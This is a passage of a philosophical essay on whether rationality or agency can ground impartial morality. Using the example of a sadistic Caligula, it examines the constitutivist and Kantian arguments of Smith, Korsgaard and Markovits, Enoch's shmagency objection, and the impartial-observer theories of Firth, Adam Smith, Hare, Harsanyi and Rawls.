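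One could insist that an ideal for agents must be one that all agents could meet together. This principle is attractive and would exclude Caligula, but it already gives each agent's success equal standing, which is very close to the impartiality that Smith wanted to derive. Robustness alone may be ethically neutral, and the moral result seems to come from Smith's requirement that the robustness be of a kind everyone can share.

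The early steps don't depend on ideal company, so a more modest version of constitutivism may survive. In *A Reason to Know* (2023), Olof Leffler uses an argument from Fichte about security from powerful and unpredictable forces of nature to conclude that even theories that base reasons on desires are committed to one universal desire, and so to a categorical reason to know our surroundings. Caligula could accept this reason without becoming any kinder, since knowing his surroundings would also help him harm people.

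### What remains of the agent's own desires

Smith derives only some of an ideal agent's desires, those to help and not to interfere. Moral reasons come from these desires and are categorical. Desires that vary from one ideal agent to another, such as a love of chess, give people hypothetical reasons, which Smith identifies with non-moral reasons. A person's actual desires therefore still determine a great deal about how he should live, but the moral part of the ideal no longer depends on them.

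In 2013 Smith made the shared desires dominant, so that ideal agents would act on their other desires only if doing so was compatible with helping and not interfering. In later versions he weighs the three kinds of reason against each other. He now allows that reasons to spend time with friends, make art or enjoy nature can sometimes outweigh a moral reason to help. Giving up an afternoon with friends to help a stranger may then be morally permissible but wrong in a non-moral sense.

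Smith says that the best option is the one whose mix of helping, not interfering and living as one chooses is most similar to the mix in a world where everyone is ideal, but he doesn't give exact weights. Both this comparison and the idea of interference are vague. Causing someone extreme agony clearly interferes with his agency and causing the faintest pain clearly doesn't, but there is no exact point between them where interference begins. Smith thinks that further argument may make the reasons more precise, and that societies can settle some of what remains unclear by adopting rules. *Which Moral Requirements Does Constitutivism Support?* (2016) argues, within a similar theory, that not interfering with people's capacities is more important than helping them to have those capacities.

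Bukoski complains that the resulting moral theory departs implausibly far from ordinary morality, and Lindeman leaves that complaint unanswered. Smith counts great white sharks, and perhaps some insects, as agents, and he thinks we have reasons to help every agent and not to interfere with it. The reason not to interfere covers only activities that don't interfere with others, so we may stop a murderer without wronging him. A shark that attacks a seal is interfering with it, so the theory seems to give us some reason to protect seals from sharks.

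The limit also means that restraining Caligula doesn't count against us. But his love of suffering is still one of his final desires. Smith's argument shows that Caligula's ideal counterpart would also want to help and not to interfere, but not that he would lose this desire. If everyone has some reason to do what he wants, as Smith (2025) says, Caligula seems to have *some* reason to torture people, even though his moral reasons outweigh it. Chappell made the same objection about Bob and the puppy, and showing that Bob has a stronger reason to refrain didn't answer it.

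## From valuing anything to valuing everyone

On Smith's argument, Caligula's ideal counterpart may keep his love of suffering, alongside the desires that agency requires. Followers of Kant try to do better by starting from that love of suffering. They argue that anyone who values anything, even other people's pain, has to value every rational being. In terms of the function $I(D, B)$, they need only the premise that $D$ isn't empty. If the argument works, it meets independence, because the ideal agent's concern for others doesn't vary with what the actual agent wants, and non-circularity, because the philosopher hasn't assumed that this concern is right.

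### Korsgaard's regress

In *The Sources of Normativity*, a set of lectures from 1992, Korsgaard (2024) starts from the idea that other animals simply act on their desires, while a person can notice a desire and ask whether it is a reason to act. Once she has asked, she needs an answer before she can go on, and the strength of the desire doesn't give her one. For Korsgaard, to call the desire a reason is to endorse acting on it after reflection. So if Caligula would have to reject his love of others' suffering on reflection, it would give him no reason to torture anyone, not even one that other reasons outweigh.

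But people need some basis for endorsing a desire. Suppose a psychiatrist is tempted to tell her friends a funny story about a patient. She decides not to, because psychiatrists keep confidences. She can then ask why being a psychiatrist should matter to her, and whatever she answers, she can ask the same thing about the answer. The Kantian argument ends this regress as follows:

1. A person who reflects can act on a desire only if she takes it to be a reason.
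2. Whether she takes it to be a reason depends on some description under which she values herself, such as friend, psychiatrist or citizen. Korsgaard calls this a practical identity.
3. She might give up any one of these identities. But if she gave up all of them, she would have no reasons at all.
4. She needs some identity because of her humanity, meaning her nature as a being who can act only for reasons. So if she treats any identity as a source of reasons, she must value her own humanity.
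5. Reasons are public. If something is a reason for one person, it has force for everyone.
6. So other people's reasons have force for her, and she must also value the humanity those reasons come from.

Caligula can't escape the first two steps by acting on every impulse without thinking. Korsgaard argues that a person who does this treats the desire of the moment as a reason, so he still has a principle.

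Having a principle doesn't make Caligula moral. Kant's categorical imperative tells us to act only on principles that we could will as laws, and Korsgaard points out that a law can cover more people or fewer. An egoist's law covers only his own life, while a moral person's law covers all rational beings. She borrows Plato's example of someone holding another man's weapon. Keeping it is wrong if he does so just because he wants it, but right if the owner has gone mad and might hurt someone. The act is the same in both cases, so whether it is right depends on how the act and its purpose fit together. But whether "keep other people's things if you want them" could be a law seems to depend on whom the law covers. If it covers everyone, nobody's property is safe, including Caligula's, but he can happily will a law that covers only himself. Korsgaard accepts that her argument is still relativistic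 at this stage, which is why she needs the claim about public reasons.

Step 4 is also open to doubt, because the source of a thing's value need not have that value itself. A mint gives coins their value as money, but the mint isn't money. In *Valuing Our Humanity*, Korsgaard (2021) reports that readers have raised this objection, and she changes the argument to meet it. She now says that to value a person is to treat what matters to that person as worth pursuing. Most of our ends have no value in themselves, so when we pursue them just because they matter to us, we show that we value ourselves.

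This is an improvement. Someone who spends his weekends on his stamp collection but thinks stamps are unimportant in themselves does seem to take himself seriously. But the argument depends on rejecting objectivism. Parfit could say that we relieve pain because of what pain is like, and that doing so shows nothing about how we value ourselves. And Caligula might want people's suffering for its own sake, without thinking that his wanting it makes it good.

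### Whether Caligula must value his victims

Suppose Caligula does value his own humanity. According to *An Adam Smithian Account of Humanity* (Ben-Moshe, 2023), Korsgaard rejects two familiar ways of getting from this to valuing other people's humanity. One, associated with Hobbes, is to show that morality is in Caligula's interest. She replies that conduct motivated by self-interest isn't moral. The other is to appeal to consistency. If Caligula's humanity gives him reasons, he must admit that his victim's humanity gives the victim reasons. Korsgaard accepts this but says it doesn't give *Caligula* any reason to care about the victim.

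To see why, we can compare two principles:

- Egoistic: everyone has reason to value their own humanity.
- Impartial: everyone has reason to value everyone's humanity.

Both principles are fully general, and neither refers to Caligula. He can accept the egoistic principle and reject the impartial one without contradicting himself. He can even agree that his victims have excellent reasons to escape, much as a chess player can agree that his opponent has reason to try to win. Korsgaard acknowledges that readers have asked her why a person can't value only his own humanity.

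So the argument depends mostly on step 5. Korsgaard supports it by analogy with Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. Roughly, if only one person could ever tell whether he was using a word correctly, there would be no difference between using it correctly and merely seeming to himself to do so. A word therefore needs a standard that other people could apply. According to Ben-Moshe, Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons. To say that something is a reason for an act is to say that someone should do the act because of it, and she thinks this takes two, one to lay down the requirement and one to obey it.

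Critics reply that the analogy rules out very little. As Ben-Moshe summarises the objection, it rules out the view that someone has a reason whenever he believes he has one. It doesn't rule out the egoist's view that someone has a reason to do something only if it serves his own interests, because an egoist can be wrong about his interests and other people can correct him. Suppose Caligula chooses a poison because he thinks it is painful, and his doctor tells him that it isn't. The doctor has understood Caligula's reason and corrected him without having to want the victim to suffer. Caligula's reasons are therefore public in the sense that other people can understand and assess them, but the analogy with language doesn't establish the much stronger sense Korsgaard needs, in which they have force for everyone.

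The stronger sense, in which every reason has force for everyone, also means that until we show that Caligula's desire to torture people gives him no reason to do it, we should worry that it gives the rest of us some reason to help him. Korsgaard can reply that his desire fails on reflection because it is incompatible with valuing his victims. But this reply assumes that he must value them, which is what the publicity of reasons was supposed to prove.

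Ben-Moshe tries to rescue a version of the conclusion using Adam Smith's account of sympathy. He admits that his version applies only to people with certain psychological capacities, mainly the capacity and desire for mutual sympathy. Most people may have these, but a Caligula with no wish to share anyone's feelings would be exempt, so the argument would again depend on what the actual agent wants.

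Whom the argument covers depends on what we value in ourselves. If it is the capacity for rational choice, the argument seems to leave out animals, as Kant did. Korsgaard now argues that we must value all sentient beings, because we each take ourselves to be ends in a sense that doesn't depend on rationality. This conclusion is attractive, but it shows that "I value myself" doesn't specify which of my features I value, or which other creatures share it. Caligula could say that he simply values being Caligula, a feature no one else shares.

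### Markovits's explanation

In *Moral Reason* (2014), Julia Markovits makes a different argument for the move from oneself to others. She doesn't claim that reasons are public by their nature. She claims that the best explanation of our own reasons commits us to valuing other people. Sobel sets out her argument in four steps:

1. If a person values something after deliberating in a procedurally rational way, that gives her a reason to pursue it.
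2. She has to explain why her valuing things has this power.
3. She can't adequately explain it by saying that each person's values give reasons only to that person.
4. The best explanation is that she is valuable, and that what valuable beings rationally value is valuable too. Other people are valuable in the same way, so what they value also gives her reasons.

Suppose a woman values pomegranates and the board game Parcheesi. She might say it is just a fact that valuing pomegranates gives her a reason to eat them, and another that valuing Parcheesi gives her a reason to play it. Markovits finds such a list of unconnected facts arbitrary and dogmatic, and would prefer the woman to say that "things matter only because they matter to us, and we matter".

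Sobel agrees that the list is unsatisfying, although he doesn't think it is contradictory. But he points out that the woman could give a general explanation without mentioning anyone's value. She could say that whatever a person rationally values gives *that person* a reason. This covers all her ends and applies to everyone, but it makes the power relative to each agent. We already accept that some powers work this way. You and I can each bind ourselves by making a promise, but nobody explains this by saying that your promises bind me.

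One of Markovits's replies is that a genuine reason must make sense to outsiders, so that a stranger could see how it counts as a reason in my circumstances. Sobel thinks a subjectivist can accept this. If my love of Parcheesi gives me a reason to play, a stranger who loved it would have a reason too. It doesn't follow that my love of Parcheesi gives strangers who hate the game a reason to play.

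She also suspects that we can recognise a parent's special reason to benefit his own child only if we think it is good, from everyone's point of view, that parents benefit their children. Many people would agree with her, but to show that Caligula is incoherent, she would have to show that denying this claim is incoherent, and Sobel observes that she offers it only as a suspicion.

Her last reply appeals to humility. If I cared only about stamps and assumed that nobody else's values counted, I would be dismissing almost everyone's judgement without grounds. Sobel grants that this argument works against someone who thinks that his own values create reasons for everyone and that other people's don't. It doesn't work against someone who gives everybody the same power over their own reasons, because he claims no special status for himself.

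A defender of Markovits could reply that Caligula is open to rational criticism even if he doesn't contradict himself, because it is irrational to prefer a worse explanation when there is clear evidence for the best one. That's fair, but the impartial explanation isn't obviously better. The question was how a person's values give reasons to that person. The agent-relative principle answers it, and Markovits's principle adds that those values give reasons to everyone else. Someone who already believes in these further reasons may prefer her explanation, but Caligula doesn't believe in them.

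Step 1 isn't compulsory either. Markovits supports it by reflective equilibrium, which starts from judgements that most of us happen to share. According to Sobel, Markovits accepted in conversation that she therefore can't assume every coherent agent will agree with it. She thinks her later arguments succeed without it, but Sobel doubts this.

Markovits also says that a man who doesn't care about the agony he will suffer tomorrow still has a reason to avoid it, because he must be concerned for all sentient beings and his future self is one of them. Sobel objects that this makes his reason too much like his reason to spare a stranger. Most of us think that a person can sensibly take more trouble to avoid his own agony than a stranger's, and that he would have a reason to avoid his own even if every argument for caring about strangers failed.

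### Why be an agent?

Enoch's objection in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) would apply even if Korsgaard could show that all agents must value one another. He imagines a "shmagent", a being very similar to an agent but without whichever feature is supposed to make moral norms apply to agents. If that feature is a commitment to valuing everyone, a shmagent can plan, choose and pursue its goals without it. Enoch asks why anyone should be an agent rather than a shmagent.

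In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) explains the objection by comparing agency with chess. You aren't playing chess unless you are trying to checkmate your opponent, and this aim makes some moves correct. But if the building is about to collapse, you have no reason to stay and move your rook just because it is the correct move. The rules of chess matter only if you have a reason to play. Enoch thinks the norms of agency likewise matter only if we have a reason to be agents, and that we can't get that reason from the norms themselves.

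One reply is that we can't stop being agents the way we can stop playing chess. Korsgaard calls agency our "plight", because even choosing not to act is a choice. Silverstein, himself a constitutivist, finds this unconvincing, since people escape agency whenever they fall asleep. Nobody can leave agency *deliberately* without performing one last action, but Silverstein's office isn't inescapable just because he has to do something in it, such as standing up, before he can leave.

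Luca Ferrero has a more careful version, which Leffler (2019) describes in *New Shmagency Worries*. Ferrero argues that agency differs from chess in two ways. Every other activity we might choose, including chess and its variants, falls within agency, and we are still exercising agency when we consider whether to be agents. So trying to question agency from the outside is self-defeating.

Enoch gave two answers in 2011. First, "you inescapably do this" doesn't imply "you should do this" any more than "you actually do this" does. If I am addicted to gambling and can't stop, it doesn't follow that I should gamble. Second, the shmagent represents a problem for anyone who thinks that agency explains reasons, and the problem remains even if it would be hypocritical of him to mention it. Ferrero replies that he uses inescapability only to show that nobody can raise the question from outside agency,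 not to explain why we should do anything. This seems right, but constitutivists still have to explain where the authority of their norms comes from.

Silverstein tries to explain it by separating two questions. The first is whether to go on being an agent. We face ordinary versions of it when we consider having a general anaesthetic or a third martini. The norms of agency can answer this question, and they may require us to stop being agents. A soldier, for example, might have most reason to throw himself on a grenade to save his comrades. This is not self-defeating, because a norm can have authority over us even when it requires us to do something that ends that authority.

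The other question is whether someone who isn't an agent has a reason to become one. Silverstein thinks this question makes no sense, because only beings who can act for reasons have reasons to act. Similarly, nobody has a reason to wake up while asleep. On Silverstein's view, a reason just is a consideration suitably related to the aim that makes someone an agent, so we don't need another reason to care about that aim.

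Leffler thinks that some non-agents could ask the question. He imagines intelligent, knowledgeable Martians who deliberate by weighing facts against one another and who act, or do something very like acting, on their beliefs and desires. Nothing in their psychology resembles a commitment to the categorical imperative, so on Korsgaard's theory they aren't agents. But suppose a Martian notices that one road home is dangerous and takes another. It is very hard to believe that the danger was no reason for her to do so. If it was a reason, Korsgaard's kind of agency doesn't explain all reasons.

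Silverstein could say that the Martians are agents and that Korsgaard has misdescribed agency. That would protect constitutivism in general but make morality harder to derive from it. If agency requires only what the Martians have, Caligula is plainly an agent, and nothing seems to follow about valuing his victims. If agency requires a commitment to everyone's humanity, he may be a shmagent, and learning that he isn't an agent in this sense would hardly trouble him. Korsgaard needs to show that he already has the commitment and is failing to live up to it, which returns us to the disputed claim that reasons are public.

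In the debate about shmagents, then, Silverstein is right that constitutivists don't owe anyone a further reason to be an agent, because insisting on one assumes that reasons come from somewhere other than agency. But Enoch is right that inescapability alone doesn't give a norm authority. Constitutivists need to show that having a reason *consists* in standing in some relation to the aim of agency. According to Silverstein, Enoch admits that such an explanation could succeed in principle. It would have to be true of the Martians as well as of us.

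Similar doubts arise about much weaker norms. Leffler (2024), in *Rationality, Shmationality*, applies the objection to theories that use agency to explain why we should be coherent, for example by intending the necessary means to what we intend. So a Humean who accepts this norm can't assume it has authority just because all agents are subject to it.

### Ideal and "shmideal" counterparts

Theories that base people's reasons on an ideal counterpart avoid Enoch's original objection. On Smith's theory, for example, our counterparts' desires give us reasons even if we aren't ideal agents and don't care about being ideal. Leffler allows that such a theory might explain the Martians' reasons too.

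But Leffler thinks a similar question arises about the counterpart. Why should we follow the advice of an ideal adviser and not that of a slightly different "shmideal" one? We don't need an ideal, perfectly sharp knife to cut bread, and an adviser might likewise be good enough without being perfect. In another of his examples, an adviser incoherently prefers lasagne to macaroni cheese, macaroni cheese to carbonara, and carbonara to lasagne. But the adviser prefers spaghetti bolognese to all three, so the incoherence doesn't affect what he recommends.

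The pasta example is not very worrying if bolognese is always available, because both advisers would then recommend the same dinner. The objection is more serious when the advisers disagree. Suppose Caligula has two fully informed and coherent counterparts. One also has Smith's desires to help and not to interfere, and the other doesn't. Smith can say that the first is a better agent, but Caligula can ask why that should determine his reasons when the second knows just as much and shares all his aims.

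Sobel's case for preferring an informed adviser to an ignorant one gives Caligula no reason to prefer the adviser who wants to help people.

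## Replacing the agent's desires with an impartial standpoint

Korsgaard and Markovits tried to show that Caligula's own values commit him to caring about other people. Other philosophers explain right and wrong by what an impartial judge would approve of or choose. The judge needn't be an idealised version of Caligula or of anyone else, so his verdicts are the same for Caligula as for everyone else. But he must favour some things over others, which requires desires or reactions of some kind. Roderick Firth started with an ordinary human being and removed everything partial. R. M. Hare and John Harsanyi gave their judges everybody's desires at once, while Rawls hid people's own desires from them and gave them new ones.

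### Firth's ideal observer

Firth published his theory in 1952 as an account of what ethical statements mean. According to Ben-Moshe, in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory*, Firth held that to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. The observer has six features:

1. He knows all the non-ethical facts.
2. He can imagine all of them fully, so he doesn't just know that a man is in pain but pictures what the pain is like.
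3. He is disinterested. He has no interests that single out a particular person or thing, such as his own profit or his own country's success.
4. He is dispassionate. He feels no jealousy, personal hatred or similar emotion towards particular people.
5. He is consistent, and reacts in the same way whenever he considers the same act.
6. In other respects he is a normal human being.

The first condition mentions only non-ethical facts because the theory would be circular if the observer already had to know which acts were wrong. Firth admitted that any plausible description of such a being would be "a partial description of God".

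The first five features don't seem to make him favour anything. If Hume was right, knowledge and imagination don't create a final desire by themselves. Disinterest and dispassion only remove desires and emotions, and consistency only requires him to repeat whatever reactions he has. A being with no desires could have all five features and still watch a man being tortured, understand it perfectly, and be consistently indifferent.

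The first five conditions don't distinguish benevolence from impartial malice. Disinterest rules out Caligula, who wants everyone else to suffer, because he makes an exception of himself. But someone who wanted everyone to suffer, himself included, would single nobody out, and he needn't be angry with any particular person either.

The theory therefore depends heavily on the requirement that the observer be "normal", which reintroduces most people's dislike of suffering. But if "normal" means typical, the ideal observer for a typically cruel population would also be cruel. If it means morally healthy, the theory is circular. Firth could reply that "normal" refers to human beings as they actually are, so imagining a crueller population does not change what is right. But members of that population could define their own observer in the same way, and Firth would need to explain why our temperament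 has more authority than theirs.

Some critics object to the requirement that the ideal observer be dispassionate. Rankin (2010), in *A Substantive Revision to Firth's Ideal Observer Theory*, discusses a related theory by Jonathan Harrison and argues that the ideal judge must be passionate, because passion motivates people to act and keeps ethical decisions within human reach. A passionate judge would help with the problem of the indifferent observer, but we would still have to specify what the judge should be passionate about.

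Richard Brandt pointed out in 1955 that two observers could meet all of Firth's conditions and still disagree. Suppose a dying woman asks whether her son is safe, and he has just been killed. Two normal people may know everything about her and imagine her last hours equally well, yet one may care more about comforting her and the other more about telling her the truth. Neither has a personal stake, and each person's reaction would be the same tomorrow. If an act is wrong only when every ideal observer would disapprove of it, then neither lying to her nor telling her the truth is wrong.

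According to Ben-Moshe, Thomas Carson concluded from this sort of case that if ideal observers would agree about some moral questions but not others, the theory supports a position between complete objectivity and complete relativism. This may be enough to condemn Caligula, since nearly every normal observer would recoil from what he does. But that condemnation would depend on human temperament rather than on a requirement of reason.

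Firth didn't derive impartiality from rationality either. He arrived at his conditions by considering what we look for in a good moral judge. We discount the opinion of a juror whose brother is on trial, for example, so we already think a judge should be disinterested. This is a reasonable way to find out what people mean by "wrong". But Caligula could accept Firth's definition, agree that torture is wrong, and still ask why an imaginary observer's disapproval should matter to him.

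### Adam Smith's impartial spectator

Adam Smith described a more human observer in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). He thought moral judgement begins with sympathy, by which he meant imagining another person's situation and coming to share that person's feelings. We approve of someone's anger if imagining what happened to him makes us about as angry as he is. If we would hardly have minded, we think he is overreacting.

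Ben-Moshe points out that Smith allowed for two ways of imagining another person's situation. A spectator can ask how he himself would feel in that situation, or how the other person feels in it. Smith's example of the second is grief for a friend who has lost his only son. The spectator imagines being the father, rather than what he, with his own character and profession, would suffer if he had a son who died.

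The spectator becomes impartial gradually. People notice others judging them and begin to see themselves as others do. This calms them, because other people feel their passions less strongly than they do. But they also discover that the people around them can be misinformed or have something to gain. Smith thought people want to deserve praise, not just receive it, so they aren't satisfied with the approval of biased neighbours. They imagine a well-informed bystander who has no connection with anyone involved, and try to see their conduct as he would.

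This avoids two of Firth's difficulties. The spectator reacts to suffering because he has ordinary human sympathies, and his verdict moves us because we already want to deserve approval. But both explanations rely on desires that most people happen to have. Someone who didn't want sympathy and didn't care whether he deserved praise would be exempt, as with Ben-Moshe's attempt to repair Korsgaard's argument.

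Smith also noticed that standards differ between countries. Politeness admired in Russia would have seemed barbarous at the French court, and frugality considered normal in Amsterdam would have seemed excessive in a Polish nobleman. These differences are harmless, but a slaveholding society might produce a spectator who judged fairly between slaveholders and ignored the slaves.

Ben-Moshe therefore distinguishes the spectator who applies a society's standards fairly from a universal spectator who can judge those standards. The universal spectator considers everyone an act affects, because leaving the slaves out would be arbitrary. A slaveholder would reply that being a slave is a difference that matters. If we answer that it isn't, we are relying on an ethical view about which differences between people matter.

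### Hare's archangel

Hare's judge has more desires than an ordinary person, not fewer. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he imagines an archangel with superhuman knowledge and powers of thought and no human weaknesses. Faced with a conflict, the archangel reasons roughly as follows:

1. He finds out what it is like to be each person affected, including how strongly each one wants what he wants.
2. He can't fully know this without coming to want, just as strongly, that the same things should happen to *him* if he were in that person's position.
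3. If he says that someone ought to do something, he must say the same about every exactly similar case, whichever position he himself occupies in it.
4. So he treats everyone's preferences as if they were all his own, and the stronger total wins.

In one of Hare's examples, a driver wants to park where somebody has left a bicycle. Suppose the driver's desire to park has a strength of 5, and the cyclist's desire that nobody move the bicycle has a strength of 2. The archangel would move it. If there were three bicycles, each with an owner who had the same desire, the owners' desires would add up to 6, and the archangel would leave the bicycles where they were.

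Step 2 is doubtful. A man on his way to a party may know that he will want to drive home drunk, and may ask a friend to take his keys. He understands the desire he will have but does not want it satisfied. Similarly, the archangel might imagine being Caligula and hope that, if he were like that, somebody would stop him. Hare replied that to think of a person as *myself* is already to endorse that person's preferences. But the man who gives up his keys thinks of the drunk driver as himself and still does not endorse the driver's desire.

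If step 2 does work, Caligula's love of suffering counts as much as any other desire of equal strength. The archangel sides with the victim only because the victim's desire not to suffer is stronger than Caligula's desire to see it. If enough spectators enjoyed the torture, the archangel would side with them. Hare accepted this implication but thought such cases were very unlikely in practice.

Hare based step 3, which introduces impartiality, on the meaning of words like "ought". He conceded that someone who makes no moral judgements can escape the argument without contradicting himself. Caligula could therefore avoid the archangel's conclusion by never claiming that he ought to do what he does.

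### An equal chance of being anyone

Harsanyi's observer can be completely selfish, because he doesn't know who he is and chooses between social arrangements as if he had an equal chance of being each person in them. Mongin (2001), in *The Impartial Observer Theorem of Social Ethics*, traces the idea to a short passage by the economist William Vickrey in 1945 and, independently, to Harsanyi in 1953. Vickrey's observer doesn't know what income he will have, but he keeps his own tastes. Mongin objects that someone who judges every position by his own tastes isn't impartial enough to make a moral judgement. From 1955, Harsanyi required the observer to judge each person's position by that person's tastes.

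If the observer also obeys the axioms of expected utility, and everyone would make the same comparisons between lives, he ranks arrangements by their average utility. With $n$ people, and $u_j(x)$ for person $j$'s utility in arrangement $x$:

$$W(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} u_j(x)$$

This looks like a derivation of utilitarianism from self-interest and ignorance. But the result depends on how we measure each person's utility. Suppose option X gives three people utilities of 10, 2 and 2, and option Y gives each of them 5. We can then double the first person's scale and leave the others alone:

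| | First person | Second person | Third person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, original scale | 10 | 2 | 2 | 4.67 |
| Y, original scale | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| X, first scale doubled | 20 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Y, first scale doubled | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6.67 |

On the original scale the observer chooses Y, and on the new one he chooses X. Nobody's preferences have changed, because an agent's utilities are unique only up to scale and zero point. If we multiply the first person's utilities by $k$, X wins whenever

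$$10k + 4 > 5k + 10$$

that is, whenever $k$ is greater than 1.2. Changing the zero point makes no difference, since it adds the same amount to both options. Mongin also reports a more radical objection, due to Amartya Sen and John Weymark. If preferences only rank outcomes, we could replace the utilities with their square roots, say, and nothing in the preferences would tell us which set of numbers to average.

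The equal chances are another assumption. Harsanyi reasoned that an impartial observer is ignorant of his position, and that someone completely ignorant should regard every position as equally likely. Mongin finds neither step compelling, and the second is especially easy to doubt. An observer might instead give himself a chance of $\tfrac{1}{2}$ of being the first person and $\tfrac{1}{4}$ of being each of the others. On the original scale, X would then score

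$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 10 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 2 = 6$$

and Y would still score 5. These chances have the same effect as doubling the first person's scale.

Most people would protest that this observer is unfair to the second and third persons. Mongin argues that "impartial" can mean either not knowing who one is or treating people equally. Equal weights follow only from the second meaning, but adopting it assumes much of what Harsanyi wanted to prove. Mongin constructs a version of the theorem that uses only the first meaning. It fixes the weights without any arbitrary choice of scale, but they are generally unequal and can differ from one observer to another.

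Harsanyi also had to decide which preferences count. Suppose torturing someone lowers the victim's utility by 10 units and raises that of each of twelve spectators by 1. Average utility rises, so the observer favours the torture. Harsanyi avoided this result by excluding antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy and malice, because they are morally objectionable. But an observer who cared only about his own prospects would not have that reason to ignore them.

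### Extended preferences

To put different people's utilities on one scale, we need to compare how well off they are. *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016) examines how someone who explains well-being by preferences can do this. Each person's preferences rank outcomes for that person, and two separate rankings don't show who is better off. Yet some comparisons are obvious. In related work, Greaves and Lederman observe that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave, and that the difference was greater than the benefit a child gets from an extra scoop of ice cream.

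Harsanyi's solution used extended preferences, which are preferences between being one person, with that person's tastes, and being another, with theirs. Suppose Makena likes meat and Laurence likes fish. Makena may prefer being herself and eating meat to being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. If we knew which gambles over such lives an observer would take, we could measure everyone's utility on a single scale, just as we measure one person's.

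Greaves and Lederman argue that such preferences make sense even though Makena can't be Laurence. They use David Lewis's example of a madman called Heimson who thinks he is Hume. Heimson may know that the man called Heimson isn't Hume, but he is deluded about who *he* is. People can have preferences about who they are in the same sense. Makena can have such a preference without forgetting who she is, because people can prefer things they know not to be the case, as a sick person can prefer to be well.

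The more serious problem is that people's extended preferences differ. In *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, Broome (1993) says he would rather be an academic with an academic's characteristics than a financial adviser with a financial adviser's. He realises that he wouldn't value knowledge as he does now if he were a financial adviser, but he prefers the academic's life because he values knowledge now. A financial adviser would probably have the opposite preference. The observer sets his own tastes aside when he imagines each life, but he still relies on them when he compares the lives.

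Harsanyi thought that this disagreement would disappear if we described the lives fully enough. Differences in preference have causes, such as upbringing, and psychological laws connect these causes with the preferences. He proposed including the causes in the description of each life. Everyone would then be comparing the same fully described lives, and he concluded that they would all rank them in the same way.

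Broome replies that this confuses what causes a preference with what the preference is about. Suppose a person cares more about comfort, $c$, and less about excitement, $e$, as he gets older. At age $t$, either of these formulas represents his preferences:

$$U = \frac{t}{100}\log c + \left(1-\frac{t}{100}\right)\log e$$

$$V = \log c + \left(\frac{100}{t}-1\right)\log e$$

At any given age, the two formulas rank every mixture of comfort and excitement in the same order. But for a mixture of 60 units of comfort and 40 of excitement, using natural logarithms, $U$ rises from 3.77 to 4.01 between the ages of 20 and 80, while $V$ falls from 18.85 to 5.02. The formulas don't measure how much he likes being old, because age appears in them only as a cause of his preferences. If they did, they would contradict each other. Similarly, a law that predicts everyone's preferences from their histories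 doesn't show which history anyone would prefer to have.

Mongin makes a similar point with a banker who envies a poor shoemaker's light heart and a shoemaker who envies the banker's money. Both may understand the two lives perfectly and make the same prediction about how far each man gets what he wants. They could still lack a shared preference, because each could prefer to be the other.

Disagreement can also affect what an observer wants for a single person. In an example that Greaves and Lederman develop from Broome's, Olga values scholarship and Neil values high earnings. Olga may think so little of Neil's values that, if she had to have them, she would prefer them to be frustrated. She would rather be a scholar who longs to be a banker than a banker who enjoys it. Harsanyi's observer has to respect each person's preferences about his own life, but Olga could be fully informed and consistent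 without doing so.

This can make comparisons of well-being go round in a circle. Suppose Ann and Ben each prefer society W to society Z for themselves. Suppose also that everybody would rather be Ann in Z than Ben in W, and would rather be Ben in Z than Ann in W. Each person's preferences can be perfectly consistent. Ann might rank being Ben in Z first, then herself in W, herself in Z, and Ben in W. But if we respect both what people want for themselves and what everyone agrees on, then, with $\succ$ for "is better off than":

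$$\text{Ann in W} \succ \text{Ann in Z} \succ \text{Ben in W} \succ \text{Ben in Z} \succ \text{Ann in W}$$

We could prevent this by counting one life as better than another only when no informed and rational person disagrees. But in a large population, somebody nearly always will. If even one such person regarded education as a curse, we could not say that it makes anyone's life better than an otherwise similar life. Alternatively, we could require rational people's preferences to match the facts about who is better off. They would then all agree, but we would need those facts to determine which preferences are rational, when we wanted preferences to explain the facts.

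Unless observers agree on how to compare lives, Harsanyi's theorem gives each of them his own utilitarian formula. An observer like Caligula, even with an equal chance of being anyone, would compare lives by his own values and might well prefer a cruel emperor's life to a contented nurse's. Broome thinks we can compare people's well-being, but only on some basis other than preferences. That could solve this problem, but the observer's choices would then depend on a theory of what makes a life good, which the theorist would have to supply.

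### Rawls's veil of ignorance

Rawls avoids these comparisons by giving everyone in his thought experiment the same desires. In *A Theory of Justice*, he imagines people choosing principles for the main institutions of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance". They know general facts about economics and psychology, but not their own class, talents or religion, what they want from life, or how they feel about risk. Unlike Harsanyi's observer, they don't assume they have an equal chance of being anyone. Mongin reports that Rawls saw nothing in their situation to justify that assumption.

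People who don't know what they want have no basis for choosing, much like Firth's observer without his normal reactions. Rawls therefore gives them a desire for primary goods: rights and liberties, opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He reasons that these are useful for almost any plan of life, so people who don't know their own plans would want more of them.

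If this is right, the desire seems almost free of ethical content, since it is only for all-purpose means. But these means are more useful for some purposes than others. Money and liberty help someone who wants to start a business more than someone who wants to live in a small community united by one religion. Thomas Nagel made this criticism of Rawls in 1973. Rawls could reply that nobody has to use the money or the liberty. A monk can give his income away, but a religious believer can't restore a united community by giving up his own freedom to leave it while others remain free to leave.

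Primary goods solve the problem of scale. Suppose the numbers in the earlier example measure shares of primary goods instead of utility. Rawls thought people behind the veil would protect basic liberties first, and then allow inequalities only if they benefited the worst-off. The worst-off person has 2 under X and 5 under Y, so people behind the veil would choose Y, however intensely the first person enjoys his share. But we still have to decide how much income is worth how much opportunity. Sen also objected that a disabled person may be able to do much less than others with the same income, and an index of primary goods doesn't measure this difference.

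In 1971 Rawls described the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice, but in 1985 he called that a mistake. The people behind the veil of ignorance choose rationally, but Rawls decides what they may know, and his reasons are ethical. He hides their class and talents from them because he thinks it unfair for people to design institutions to suit circumstances they owe to luck. He also came to explain primary goods as what people need as free and equal citizens, and this conception of citizens is explicitly a moral ideal.

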